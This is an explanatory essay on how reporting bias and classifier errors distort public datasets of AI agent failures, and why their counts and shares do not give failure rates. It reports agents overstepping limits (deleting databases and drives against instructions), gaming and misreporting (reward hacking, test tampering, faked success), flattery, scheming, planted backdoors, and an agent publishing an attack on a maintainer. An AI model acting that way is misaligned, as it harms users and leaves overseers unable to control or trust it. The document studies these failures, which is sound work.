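# Reporting Bias and Classifier Errors in Public Datasets of AI Agent Failures

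## Public collections of AI agent failures and what a failure rate requires

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks for a user by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing websites or sending messages. Agents sometimes do things their users did not want. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent on the platform Replit, which in July 2025 reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Users describe some of these episodes in public, journalists write about a few of them, and several projects gather the accounts into public collections. The totals in these collections count accounts of failures, so they depend on how many people use agents, how many of those people complain in public, and how a classifier sorts the complaints, as well as on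 how often agents fail. Commentators nevertheless quote the totals as evidence of how common such failures are.

### Reward Hacking in the Wild

Reward Hacking in the Wild is a corpus of AI agent failures built from public posts. In late July 2026, its home page, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, listed 3,607 user-reported incidents of agents misbehaving. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score on a measure of success without doing the intended task, for instance by editing a test so that faulty code passes. The corpus covers much more than reward hacking, and only 6.0% of its entries carry that label.

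The compilers collect posts from GitHub issues (the pages where users of a software project file bugs), the forums Hacker News and LessWrong, and X, along with records from an older collection, the AI Incident Database. They convert everything to a common format, and a language model then labels each report against a set of misbehaviour categories. The 3,607 published reports exclude every X post, because X expects other sites to embed posts instead of rehosting their text, and every AI Incident Database record, because of its licence. They also exclude reports with a confidence below 0.9, presumably the classifier's own confidence in its answer. The first two exclusions are unrelated to the quality of the reports, and they skew the table below towards people who write software and discuss it on GitHub and Hacker News.

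| Label | Share of 3,607 | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% | 328 |
| Unauthorized access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% | 87 |
| Excessive exploration | 2.3% | 84 |
| Unauthorized communication | 2.0% | 73 |
| Credential misuse | 1.4% | 49 |
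| Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |
| Self modification | 0.7% | 24 |
| Hidden backdoors | 0.4% | 15 |

Overeagerness here means roughly that the agent did what the user asked and then did more, such as rewriting files nobody had mentioned. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. One report can carry several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. (The compilers' note on method mentions fourteen categories, and the published table has thirteen.)

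The reports are also rated by severity, and most of the ratings are mild. Negligible reports, meaning no real damage, number 1,468 (40.7%), and minor ones, meaning a recoverable loss, number 1,373 (38.1%). Another 618 (17.1%) are significant, with a real cost to recover, and 121 (3.4%) are severe, with irreversible or critical harm. The remaining 27 are marked "missing or unparsed", which suggests that a language model also produced the severity ratings.

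The compilers describe the contents as "Reports, not verified events." Nobody has checked that the deleted files existed or that the agent deleted them.

### Five other collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers harms from AI systems of every kind. In *Initial Collection Methodology*, its editors contrast AI with American aviation, where the law requires operators to report accidents. No such duty existed for AI, so they built the database from events notorious enough to appear in the popular or research press, and they advise readers to treat it as a record of "public incidents". On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was incident 1697 (report 7977). It concerned a police officer who had used a licence-plate reader to track a woman, which suggests that much of the database is not about agents.

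The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which draws on a news feed that OECD staff say covers 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards events that seem unrelated, and a larger one classifies each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or neither. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. By early November 2026, the monitor's main page, OECD's *AIM*, showed a combined total of about 18,712 incidents and hazards. It listed Poland's purchase of military drones as a hazard.

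The Loss of Control Observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London research organisation, and has funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method, in which language models screen and score posts on X that include a screenshot or a shared chat. The paper reports 698 incidents of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend) or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, according to *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026).

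Kumar and colleagues at Anaconda, a software company that sells agent-security products, compiled the Agent Incident Registry. It holds 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, and each record must have a source and a verbatim quotation. Of these records, 285 are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed to a vendor or attacks that they demonstrated, rather than failures in ordinary use.

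METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, keeps the smallest collection. Its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries in mid-2026. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents (nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models) and 2 from anonymous companies. METR scores each entry for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

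The collections differ a good deal in who does the work.

| Collection | Who reports | Who selects | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Users on GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong | The compilers, with a confidence threshold | A language model |
| AI Incident Database | Mostly journalists; anyone can submit a report | Editors | Human annotators, with optional taxonomies |
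| OECD AIM | Journalists | Language models | Language models |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Users on X | Keyword search, then language models | A language model; staff review high scorers |
| Agent Incident Registry | Vendors, security researchers, courts, the press | A human curator | The curator; a second person checks |
| METR's list | METR's evaluators and AI companies | METR staff, with a language model searching public documents | Claude Opus 4.7 |

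None of the six collections counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues are the most explicit about this, stating that no count in their paper estimates incidence, prevalence or the risk of any vendor's product. METR presumably knows how many runs its own evaluations contained and could work out a failure rate for them. That rate cannot be calculated from its list, because METR staff found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating and listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

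### Reports, incidents, exposure and rates

A *report* is one post, complaint or article saying that an AI system misbehaved. An *incident* is one distinct event, which may have many reports or none. The collections do not use these words consistently. Reward Hacking in the Wild counts each post as an incident and describes no step that merges posts about the same event, so its incidents are reports in this sense. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged 895 reports into 698 incidents. One report can also cover many incidents. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in AIM, but it covers the whole CLTR study of nearly 700 cases.

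A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the *exposure*, which is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. If an agent runs 200,000 sessions and deletes something it should have kept in 50 of them, its rate of wrongful deletion is 1 in 4,000 sessions. The count of failures has to include deletions that nobody posted about or even noticed.

Calculating a failure rate is simple, but choosing a unit of exposure is harder. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) identifies self-driving cars as the one field of AI where this problem is largely solved, because companies record miles driven and regulators can compute crashes per million miles. For medicine, he lists at least three possible units: model outputs, clinical decisions informed by a model, and patient encounters in which a model was running. Each unit gives a different rate for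 the same set of harms.

An agent's failure rate is not much use without its unit, because the unit can change which of two agents looks worse. Suppose that agent A works in sessions of 200 commands and fails in 2 sessions out of 1,000, while agent B works in sessions of 10 commands and fails in 1 session out of 1,000. A fails twice as often per session, but B fails ten times as often per command (once in 10,000 commands, compared with once in 100,000 for A). A company deciding how many sessions to supervise would want the per-session rate, while an engineer deciding whether to let an agent run commands without approval might prefer the per-command rate.

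### From failures to counts

Suppose that the unit is the session. The number of reports that end up under a given label then follows from this equation:

C_j = Σ_k N · p_k · r_k · m_kj + F_j

C_j is the published count for label j, such as the 1,566 reports under "overeagerness". N is the exposure, here the number of agent sessions. The index k runs over the types of failure that actually occur, and p_k is the rate of type k, so N · p_k is the number of type-k failures that occurred.

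The *reporting probability* r_k is the chance that such a failure ends up in the dataset. Someone has to notice the failure and report it somewhere the compilers search, and the report has to pass screening and any publication rules. Reward Hacking in the Wild excludes from its published table any failure that the victim mentions only on X, so r_k is zero for these failures, however serious they are.

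The next symbol, m_kj, is the chance that a report of a type k failure receives label j. With perfect labelling it would be 1 for the right label and 0 for all the others. F_j is the number of false positives, meaning entries under label j where no failure took place: a joke, a hypothetical, a user who misread the logs. The sign Σ_k adds up the contributions of all the failure types, because reports of several different types can land under one label. (The equation also assumes at most one report for each failure. Where duplicates get through, r_k becomes an average number of reports per failure and can exceed 1.)

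A hypothetical example shows how the terms interact. Suppose agents run 1,000,000 sessions and fail in two ways. They overstep their task in 2% of sessions and destroy data in 0.1%, which makes 20,000 oversteps and 1,000 destructive failures. Most people don't mind an overstep much, so only 1 in 1,000 reaches the dataset. Lost data makes people angry, so 1 in 20 destructive failures reaches it. The dataset therefore contains 20 reports of overstepping and 50 of destruction. The classifier gives the label "overeagerness" to 80% of the overstepping reports and 30% of the destruction reports, which is 16 + 15 = 31 reports, and 4 false positives bring the count to 35. It gives the label "destructive actions" to 5% of the overstepping reports and 90% of the destruction reports, which is 1 + 45 = 46, and 2 false positives bring the count to 48. The table therefore ranks overeagerness below destructive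 actions, 35 to 48, even though overstepping was twenty times as common as destruction.

Someone who saw only the 35 and the 48 could not calculate the 2% and the 0.1% from them. In general, each label gives one equation, and there are many more unknowns than equations. If 13 types of failure corresponded to the 13 labels in the published table, the reader would have 13 known counts and 209 unknowns: one N, 13 rates, 13 reporting probabilities, 169 labelling probabilities and 13 false-positive counts.

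Better labelling would help, but it would not be enough to determine the failure rate. Even if the classifier made no errors, the equation would reduce to C_j = N · p_j · r_j, and the count would fix only the product of the three terms. The table below shows the rate of overeagerness that the count of 1,566 would imply for two invented session totals and three invented reporting probabilities.

| Sessions | 1 failure in 100 enters the dataset | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
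|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 1 billion | 0.016% | 0.16% | 1.6% |

The same count is consistent with a failure rate of one in six sessions and with one in about 6,400. Knowing N would remove only one of the two sources of this spread.

The report counts also can't reliably show which types of failure are more common. Overeagerness has 4.8 times as many reports as sycophancy, but users may never notice that an agent has flattered them. If sycophantic failures were a tenth as likely as overeager ones to enter the dataset, the same counts would mean that sycophancy happened about twice as often as overeagerness.

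People can estimate the labelling errors and false positives by re-reading a sample of the reports, and the companies that run agents can count sessions. The reporting probability is harder to estimate because that requires some knowledge of the failures nobody reported. There is some indication that it is low. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relayed an Axios story that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, well above the 3,607 in Reward Hacking in the Wild. But an "episode" in that story may not match an incident in any public collection, so the comparison suggests that the reporting probability is low but can't be used to estimate it.

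### Reading a share as a rate

A percentage, unlike a raw count, is easy to mistake for a failure rate. *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (2026), a guide to the settings of OpenAI's coding agent, draws on the Reward Hacking in the Wild table and refers to "the 43.4% overeagerness rate". The next item in the same list acknowledges that nobody knows how many sessions took place, so the failure rate per session is unknown. But a reader who sees "the 43.4% overeagerness rate" on its own could easily conclude that agents overstep in four sessions out of ten.

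The table shows only that 43.4% of the 3,607 reports the compilers published are labeled "overeagerness". Those reports leave out every session that went well and every failure that went unreported.

The equation makes it clear why no amount of care with the percentage can turn it into a rate. If false positives are few enough to ignore, the share of reports with label j is

share_j = Σ_k p_k · r_k · m_kj / Σ_k p_k · r_k

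N cancels out of the fraction, and so does any factor common to every p_k. If every p_k doubled, or fell to a hundredth of its value, the share would stay the same. For example, one agent might overstep in 1% of sessions and fail in some other way in 1.3%, while another oversteps in 0.01% and fails in some other way in 0.013%. With equal reporting and correct labels, overeagerness would make up 43.5% of the reports for both agents, although the first fails a hundred times as often.

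The guide's closing warning that 20.5% of incidents cause significant or severe harm has the same problem. The figure is the sum of the top two severity levels, 17.1% and 3.4%, among published reports only. People are probably more willing to report a lost database than an unnecessary edit. If so, serious harm occurs in less than 20.5% of all failures and in an even smaller share of all sessions.

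The guide also lists X among the sources of the 3,607 reports, but the compilers had removed every X post before counting. This error matters because the shares depend on which reports the compilers publish. If they restored the X posts, the 43.4% and 20.5% shares would probably both change, even though the agents' behavior had not.

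## Which failures get noticed, posted and collected

Removing the X posts was one of the last steps at which a failure could drop out of Reward Hacking in the Wild, but most had probably dropped out much earlier, because the user never noticed them or saw no point in writing about them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record of it and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and judge it to be within their scope.

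For posts about agents, it helps to divide the funnel a little more finely, into eight steps. The reporting probability r_k is then a product:

r_k = d · n · b · w · f · s · t · c

Here d is the chance that the failure leaves anything a user could detect, and n is the chance that the user notices it. The user must then blame the AI (b), want to post about the failure (w) and be free to do so (f). The post must appear on a platform that the compilers search (s), match their search terms (t), and pass the curators' selection and publication rules (c). Each probability applies only to failures that have passed all the earlier steps.

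Because the probabilities multiply, modest differences at each step produce a large difference overall. If one type of failure has a 60% chance of passing each of eight steps and another has a 30% chance, the first is 256 times as likely to reach the dataset (about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 15,000).

### From the failure to the post

Users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than faked work, which can look just like finished work. Shetty and Jain (2025) studied GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster. They found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the benchmark's correctness tests missed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have known to report them.

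Evidence of a hidden failure is often in records that users don't see or don't share. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that incident databases are voluntary and so usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, which someone who looks only at the finished code would miss.

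Some types of failure may be almost invisible outside a laboratory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's stated reasons differ from its real ones, and suggest that it may be too subtle for users to notice. The absence of a behaviour from a public collection is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't occur.

Users also overlook visible failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 described a specific failure. Each participant then read a description and a short scenario for 5 of 23 types of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. Of the 16 people who read about over-positivity (excessive flattery or apology), 13 said they had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted.

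The types of failure that the participants judged most severe were also the ones they judged hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and people who had never experienced a failure rated it as harder to notice than people who had. Even so, the ratings don't support the idea that public collections catch the worst cases.

Once users notice that something is wrong, they have to attribute it to the agent. This is easy when a log shows the agent's delete command, but a bug that surfaces three weeks later could equally be a colleague's work or the user's own. Even specialists find causes hard to establish. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and regard some uncertainty about causes as unavoidable. Diffuse harms may never be traced to their source. Mengesha and colleagues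 give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, whose operator eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

Users are also more likely to post about a shock or a loss than about a nuisance. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that incident collections favour sudden, alarming events and those that end up in court. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. Similarly, an agent that adds a little needless code in every session can do real damage over a year without causing any single incident that its user would think worth posting about.

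Severity ratings suggest that this filter is strong. In Reward Hacking in the Wild, 3.4% of reports are rated "severe". *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of 20,574 coding sessions and found damage that was hard to reverse in only 0.07% of the failures that developers objected to. The two scales differ, so the roughly fiftyfold gap is only a loose indication of the filter's strength.

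Confidentiality can prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues note in their account of under-reporting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that organisations worried about their reputations withhold the failures that would be most useful for governance, including subtle ones they discover in their own deployments. The public hears mainly about dramatic cases, such as the agent that deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta. Hobbyists and open-source developers can post freely, so the agent failures they see are probably over-represented compared with those inside banks or hospitals.

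### From the post to the dataset

Datasets that rely on GitHub issues over-represent the failures of coding agents. A traveller whose agent books the wrong flight is more likely to contact the company's support desk than to open a GitHub issue, so the complaint won't appear in any public dataset.

Searching elsewhere does not easily correct this. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities devoted to using agents for research, writing and administrative work, but found only largely inactive ones with fewer than 100 members. They settled on eight larger communities, whose members differed in what they complained about. People who run models on their own computers complained more about agents that kept going without making progress, while members of the forum for Claude, Anthropic's model, complained more about flattery and agents that misreported their work. Adding or dropping one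 community would therefore change the apparent mix of failures.

The search terms exclude more reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' query required an image or a shared chat, a mention of AI, and either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear. About 3.4 million posts matched. The query excluded posts that described a failure only in text. It also favoured failures that fit on one screen over those that emerge across a long session, and failures that surprise people over those they have come to expect.

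The curators then apply their own standards. On Shaffer Shane and colleagues' nine-point scale, a claim of scheming with no transcript, screenshot or link scores 2, and a post needs 5 to count as an incident. Kumar and colleagues set aside 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. Reward Hacking in the Wild's confidence threshold of 0.9 presumably favours users who knew exactly what had gone wrong and explained it clearly over those who suspected an agent had faked a result but could not show it. Such standards probably make the average report more reliable, but they also remove more of the failures that are hard to prove.

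### Why a common failure can have few reports

In a hypothetical set of 100 million sessions, agents fail in two ways. In 1 of every 10,000 sessions, an agent deletes files it should have kept, for a total of 10,000 deletions. In 1 of every 100 sessions, an agent fakes success, for instance by claiming it ran a test when it didn't, for a total of 1,000,000 faked results. In this example, 1 deletion in 50 would reach the dataset, compared with 1 faked result in 50,000. The table gives one invented set of probabilities that would produce these rates.

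| Step | Deleted files | Faked success |
|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves something a user could detect | 100% | 50% |
| The user notices it | 100% | 4% |
| The user blames the agent | 80% | 50% |
| The user wants to post | 25% | 4% |
| The user is free to post | 50% | 50% |
| The compilers search that platform | 50% | 50% |
| The post matches the search terms | 80% | 40% |
| The post survives selection and publication rules | 50% | 50% |
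| **All eight steps** | **1 in 50** | **1 in 50,000** |
| **Failures** | **10,000** | **1,000,000** |
| **Reports** | **200** | **20** |

Reports of deletion outnumber reports of faked success ten to one, although deletion is a hundred times rarer. Most of the distortion arises because users often don't notice faked results (a factor of 25) and have little interest in posting about them (a factor of about 6). Confidentiality and the choice of platform halve the number of reports, but in this example they affect both types equally, so they don't change the ratio. If the same is true of real reports, searching more platforms would produce a larger dataset with much the same bias.

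Real reporting probabilities can be lower than 1 in 50,000. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, they found only three individual cases for that year in the OECD's monitor, which is less than one in a million. The 4 million figure is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, but even if it were ten times too high, the reporting probability would still be below 1 in 100,000. The three recorded cases had all ended in suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm, so they also illustrate which kinds of failures get recorded.

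There is some direct evidence that public posts are a poor guide to which agent failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 instances of failure. They then compared the number of instances of each type with the share of survey participants who had experienced it. The table shows three of the most commonly experienced types and the three least common.

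| Type of failure | Instances on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 90 | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 89 | 13 of 16 |
| Unwarranted confidence | 237 | 13 of 17 |
| Bypassing security controls | 88 | 5 of 17 |
| Apparent success that misses the real goal | 127 | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 163 | 1 of 14 |

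Reddit users described nearly twice as many leaks of private information as cases of flattery, although far more survey participants had experienced flattery. Across all 23 types of failure, the correlation between the Reddit and survey rankings was 0.03, or practically zero. Some of that mismatch is probably noise, because only 14 to 17 people judged each type. The survey also asked whether people had ever experienced a failure, so a failure that most people have experienced may still be rare per session. Participants couldn't report failures they had never noticed, so the survey may also understate hidden ones.

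The same reasoning applies to the smallest counts in Reward Hacking in the Wild, which has 622 reports of destructive actions, 45 of test tampering and 15 of hidden backdoors. Assuming the labels are correct, test tampering would be as common as destructive actions if it were 14 times less likely to be reported. Hidden backdoors would have to be 41 times less likely to be reported. Both factors are much smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the worked example.

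Independent evidence suggests that the low count for test tampering is misleading. According to MIRI, modern agents often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. Shetty and Jain's benchmark result also shows that reward hacking can be common without the tests revealing it. Cheating may well be less common in everyday work than on benchmarks, which give agents a score to maximize, but 45 reports are no reason to think it is rare there.

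A backdoor is a concealed way into a system, and a user who never audits the code will not learn of one that works. Fifteen reports of backdoors could therefore mean either that agents almost never planted them or that agents planted thousands and users found almost none.

The compilers' essay for Reward Hacking in the Wild describes two main problems, agents that do too much and agents whose work only looks finished. Overeagerness, the label for doing too much, has 1,566 reports. The three labels that seem closest to work that only looks finished (reward hacking, metric spoofing and test tampering) have at most 349 reports combined. This difference may arise simply because users notice an unwanted change more easily than a missing one.

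### How sourcing sets the mix

The Agent Incident Registry has 336 records of generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. Kumar and colleagues attribute that share to the composition of the collection, which depends on where the compilers looked. The effect is clear when the 336 records are divided by how each event became public.

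| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to a vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Realized harm occurred in 78 of the 94 events from the field but in only 3 of the 242 disclosures and demonstrations. Overall, 24% of records involved realized harm. If researchers had published half as many disclosures and demonstrations, that share would have been about 37%, with no change in the harm agents did in the field. One research site, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the records, none with realized harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

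METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has a similar problem with companies. METR could include only incidents published in enough detail, so a company that describes its models' misbehaviour at length will look worse than one that says little. Of the list's 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (documents a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

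METR chose the most interesting cases from its own evaluations, which also affects how severe the incidents appear. Of the 44 incidents on the list, 25 (57%) involved both overreach and deception. That share probably overstates how often the two occur together, because dull cases of cheating were less likely to make the list. The list could also understate severity, since METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

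The AI Incident Database depends heavily on a small number of contributors. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them appear to submit articles they happen to come across. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most prolific were current or former editors. Richards and her co-authors warn that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics from the database.

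### Reports of failures that did not happen

Many failures go unreported, but a published count is a minimum only if the false reports in it don't outnumber the failures it misses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate of scheming-related behaviour is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data. Mengesha and colleagues likewise think a database that overcounts some incidents is still a reasonable lower bound for most harms.

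If labelling is perfect apart from false positives, the count for one type of failure is C = N · p · r + F, where N · p is the true number of failures. The count exceeds the true number when

F > N · p · (1 − r)

That is, false reports have to outnumber the real failures that went unreported. This is very unlikely for agent failures as a whole. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 failures in 20,574 sessions, more than four times the number of reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild, and those sessions were a tiny part of all agent use.

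For a rare and dramatic type of failure, false reports could easily outnumber unreported failures. Suppose agents planted 10 backdoors in a year, and users found and reported 1 of them. If 14 other users mistakenly reported leftover debugging code as a backdoor, the dataset would contain 15 reports, 50% more than the number of actual backdoors.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that false reports can come from doctored screenshots, exaggerated or invented claims, ordinary errors that users present as scheming, and experimental behaviour that looks like real use. They regard shared chat links as reliable because users cannot alter them, but many agents work outside a chat window, where a screenshot may be the only evidence. They prompt the language model that scores incidents to mark down jokes, promotional posts and implausible transcripts, and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.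 These precautions help, though a careful forgery could still pass. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a level at which the rubric allows partial evidence, minor behaviour or some concerns about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

A report can also describe an incident accurately but get its cause wrong. In one case from the same study, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive. The user may have described the loss accurately, but an agent that misreads an instruction is not scheming. The paper acknowledges that such misunderstandings may explain its more severe cases better than scheming does.

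Sometimes the user's instructions contribute to a failure. A language model attributed 15% of the failures in Tang and colleagues' sessions to ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent instructions. Readers of public posts rarely see the whole conversation, so it is harder for them to tell when this has happened.

Agents' confessions deserve particular caution. In several incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe, an agent admitted that it had lied or acted from a hidden motive after its user confronted it. In one, an agent that had recommended a system design later admitted to a "control bias". Language models tend to agree with their users, and 15 of the 17 participants whom Mittal and colleagues asked about this had experienced it. An agent might therefore confess to a motive because its user suggested one, so a record of what it did, such as a log of deleted files, is much better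 evidence than its confession.

It is safe to assume that the true number of failures is higher than the reported number, both overall and for common failures that users seldom notice. This assumption is much less safe for scheming or sabotage, because accusations attract attention and the evidence is often a screenshot or a confession.

### What voluntary reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour occurs, even if nobody knows how many agents have faced the same situation. In early 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh documented the episode, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for such an attack.

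Reddit posts gave a poor ranking of failures but were a much better guide to which failures exist. Mittal and colleagues built their list of 23 types from the posts, and every type had happened to at least one survey participant. When participants relied on memory alone, they mentioned only 14. A search of thousands of posts also revealed six types that the researchers had missed in their first, smaller sample.

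Unconfirmed reports can also suggest experiments. In one screenshot from Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection, the separate model that summarises Claude's reasoning for users appears to refuse to process the reasoning because it contains disguised text. The researchers could not verify the screenshot, but a laboratory could test whether a model will try to mislead another model that reports on its reasoning.

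Reports can also expose gaps in existing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agent security. In every test case, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. InjecAgent therefore doesn't cover the registry's 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, including some in which agents ran destructive commands or published things without being told to.

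## When a rise in reports means a rise in failures

A collection that captures only one failure in a thousand can still measure a trend if that share stays constant from month to month. Shaffer Shane and colleagues rely on this argument. They accept that their counts are unreliable as absolute numbers but think they can indicate whether scheming is becoming more or less prevalent.

For a single type of failure, and leaving labelling errors aside, the count in any period is C = N · p · r. Dividing a later count by an earlier one gives

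C₂/C₁ = (N₂/N₁) · (p₂/p₁) · (r₂/r₁)

The constant-bias assumption is that the reporting probability r is the same in both periods. The last fraction then equals 1, however small r is, and the growth in reports equals the growth in the number of failures, N · p. Calculating the growth in the failure rate also requires the growth in exposure.

When a total combines several types of failure, inferring a rise in failures from a rise in reports also requires assuming that the mix of types stays the same. In the earlier hypothetical example, 10,000 deletions led to 200 reports and 1,000,000 faked results led to 20. If deletions then double and faked results halve, the dataset receives 410 reports instead of 220, a rise of 86%, even though the number of failures has fallen by almost half and neither reporting probability has changed.

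### The rise from October 2025 to March 2026

The best-known trend in reports of agent failures comes from the Loss of Control Observatory's first study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured the growth in incidents between the first and last 32 days of their data (12 October to 12 November 2025 and 9 February to 12 March 2026) and compared it with the growth in two broader series of posts.

| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
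|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed pre-screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Reported incidents rose from 2.0 to 10.0 a day. Day-to-day chance variation can't explain a difference that large (the paper reports a p-value of about 5 in a trillion). But a rise caused by a change in reporting habits would give an equally small p-value, so the test can't distinguish more failures from more reporting.

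The two comparison series help a little. If X had only gained users, or if people had begun to complain more about AI in general, all three series should have grown by similar factors. In the paper's statistical model, incidents grow by about 47% a month, or about 27% after controlling for the daily volume of both kinds of post. The lower rate amounts to roughly a 2.6-fold rise over the 120 days between the midpoints of the two periods.

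Neither series controls for growth in the use of agents. Angry posts about AI may be about chatbots, generated images or AI companies, so if the number of people running agents quadrupled, many more files would be deleted but the volume of negative posts might not change much.

The series may also have risen partly because users became better at documenting failures. The search query required an image or a shared chat, so the 1.7-fold figure already includes any general growth in posting pictures. But any picture satisfied the query, while an incident also had to reach the score threshold, which normally takes a convincing transcript or screenshot. The share of pre-screened posts that reached the threshold rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. This could be because agents behaved worse or because users included the relevant part of the log more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention both possibilities.

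The comparison could also understate a real increase. If agents misbehave more, more posts about misbehaviour will pass pre-screening, so adjusting for those posts may remove part of the increase.

Suppose that agent use doubled between the two periods and the reporting probability rose by half. These changes alone would triple the count, so the failure rate per session would have risen by a factor of 4.9/3, or about 1.6. The table gives the change in the failure rate under this and other invented assumptions.

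| Agent use | Reporting probability unchanged | 1.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Doubled | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Quadrupled | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The news site Common Dreams said disobedience was happening "nearly five times as often" as in October. That is correct only under the assumptions in the top left cell, where agent use and reporting both stayed constant for four months. With twice the use and 2.5 times the reporting, both fairly large changes, reports would have risen fivefold even if agents were no worse in March than in October.

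### What else can change between two periods

Agent use and reporting habits probably changed during the study because companies released many new products. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in November 2025. A new product can affect every term in the equation. It brings in new users, may fail more or less often than older products, and probably has early adopters who are keener than most people to post about what it does.

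New products can also make sessions longer. If agents that work through someone's inbox all day become popular, the failure rate per session will rise even if the rate per command stays the same.

Search terms must be updated as new products appear. The study's published list includes OpenClaw, its earlier names Clawdbot and Moltbot, and Google's Antigravity, so whoever completed the list knew which products had become popular by the end of the period. This probably had little effect on the count, because the list also contains general terms such as "AI" and "LLM". The problem is bigger for a monitor that runs for years, because its staff must keep adding names, and each addition can raise the count without any change in how agents behave.

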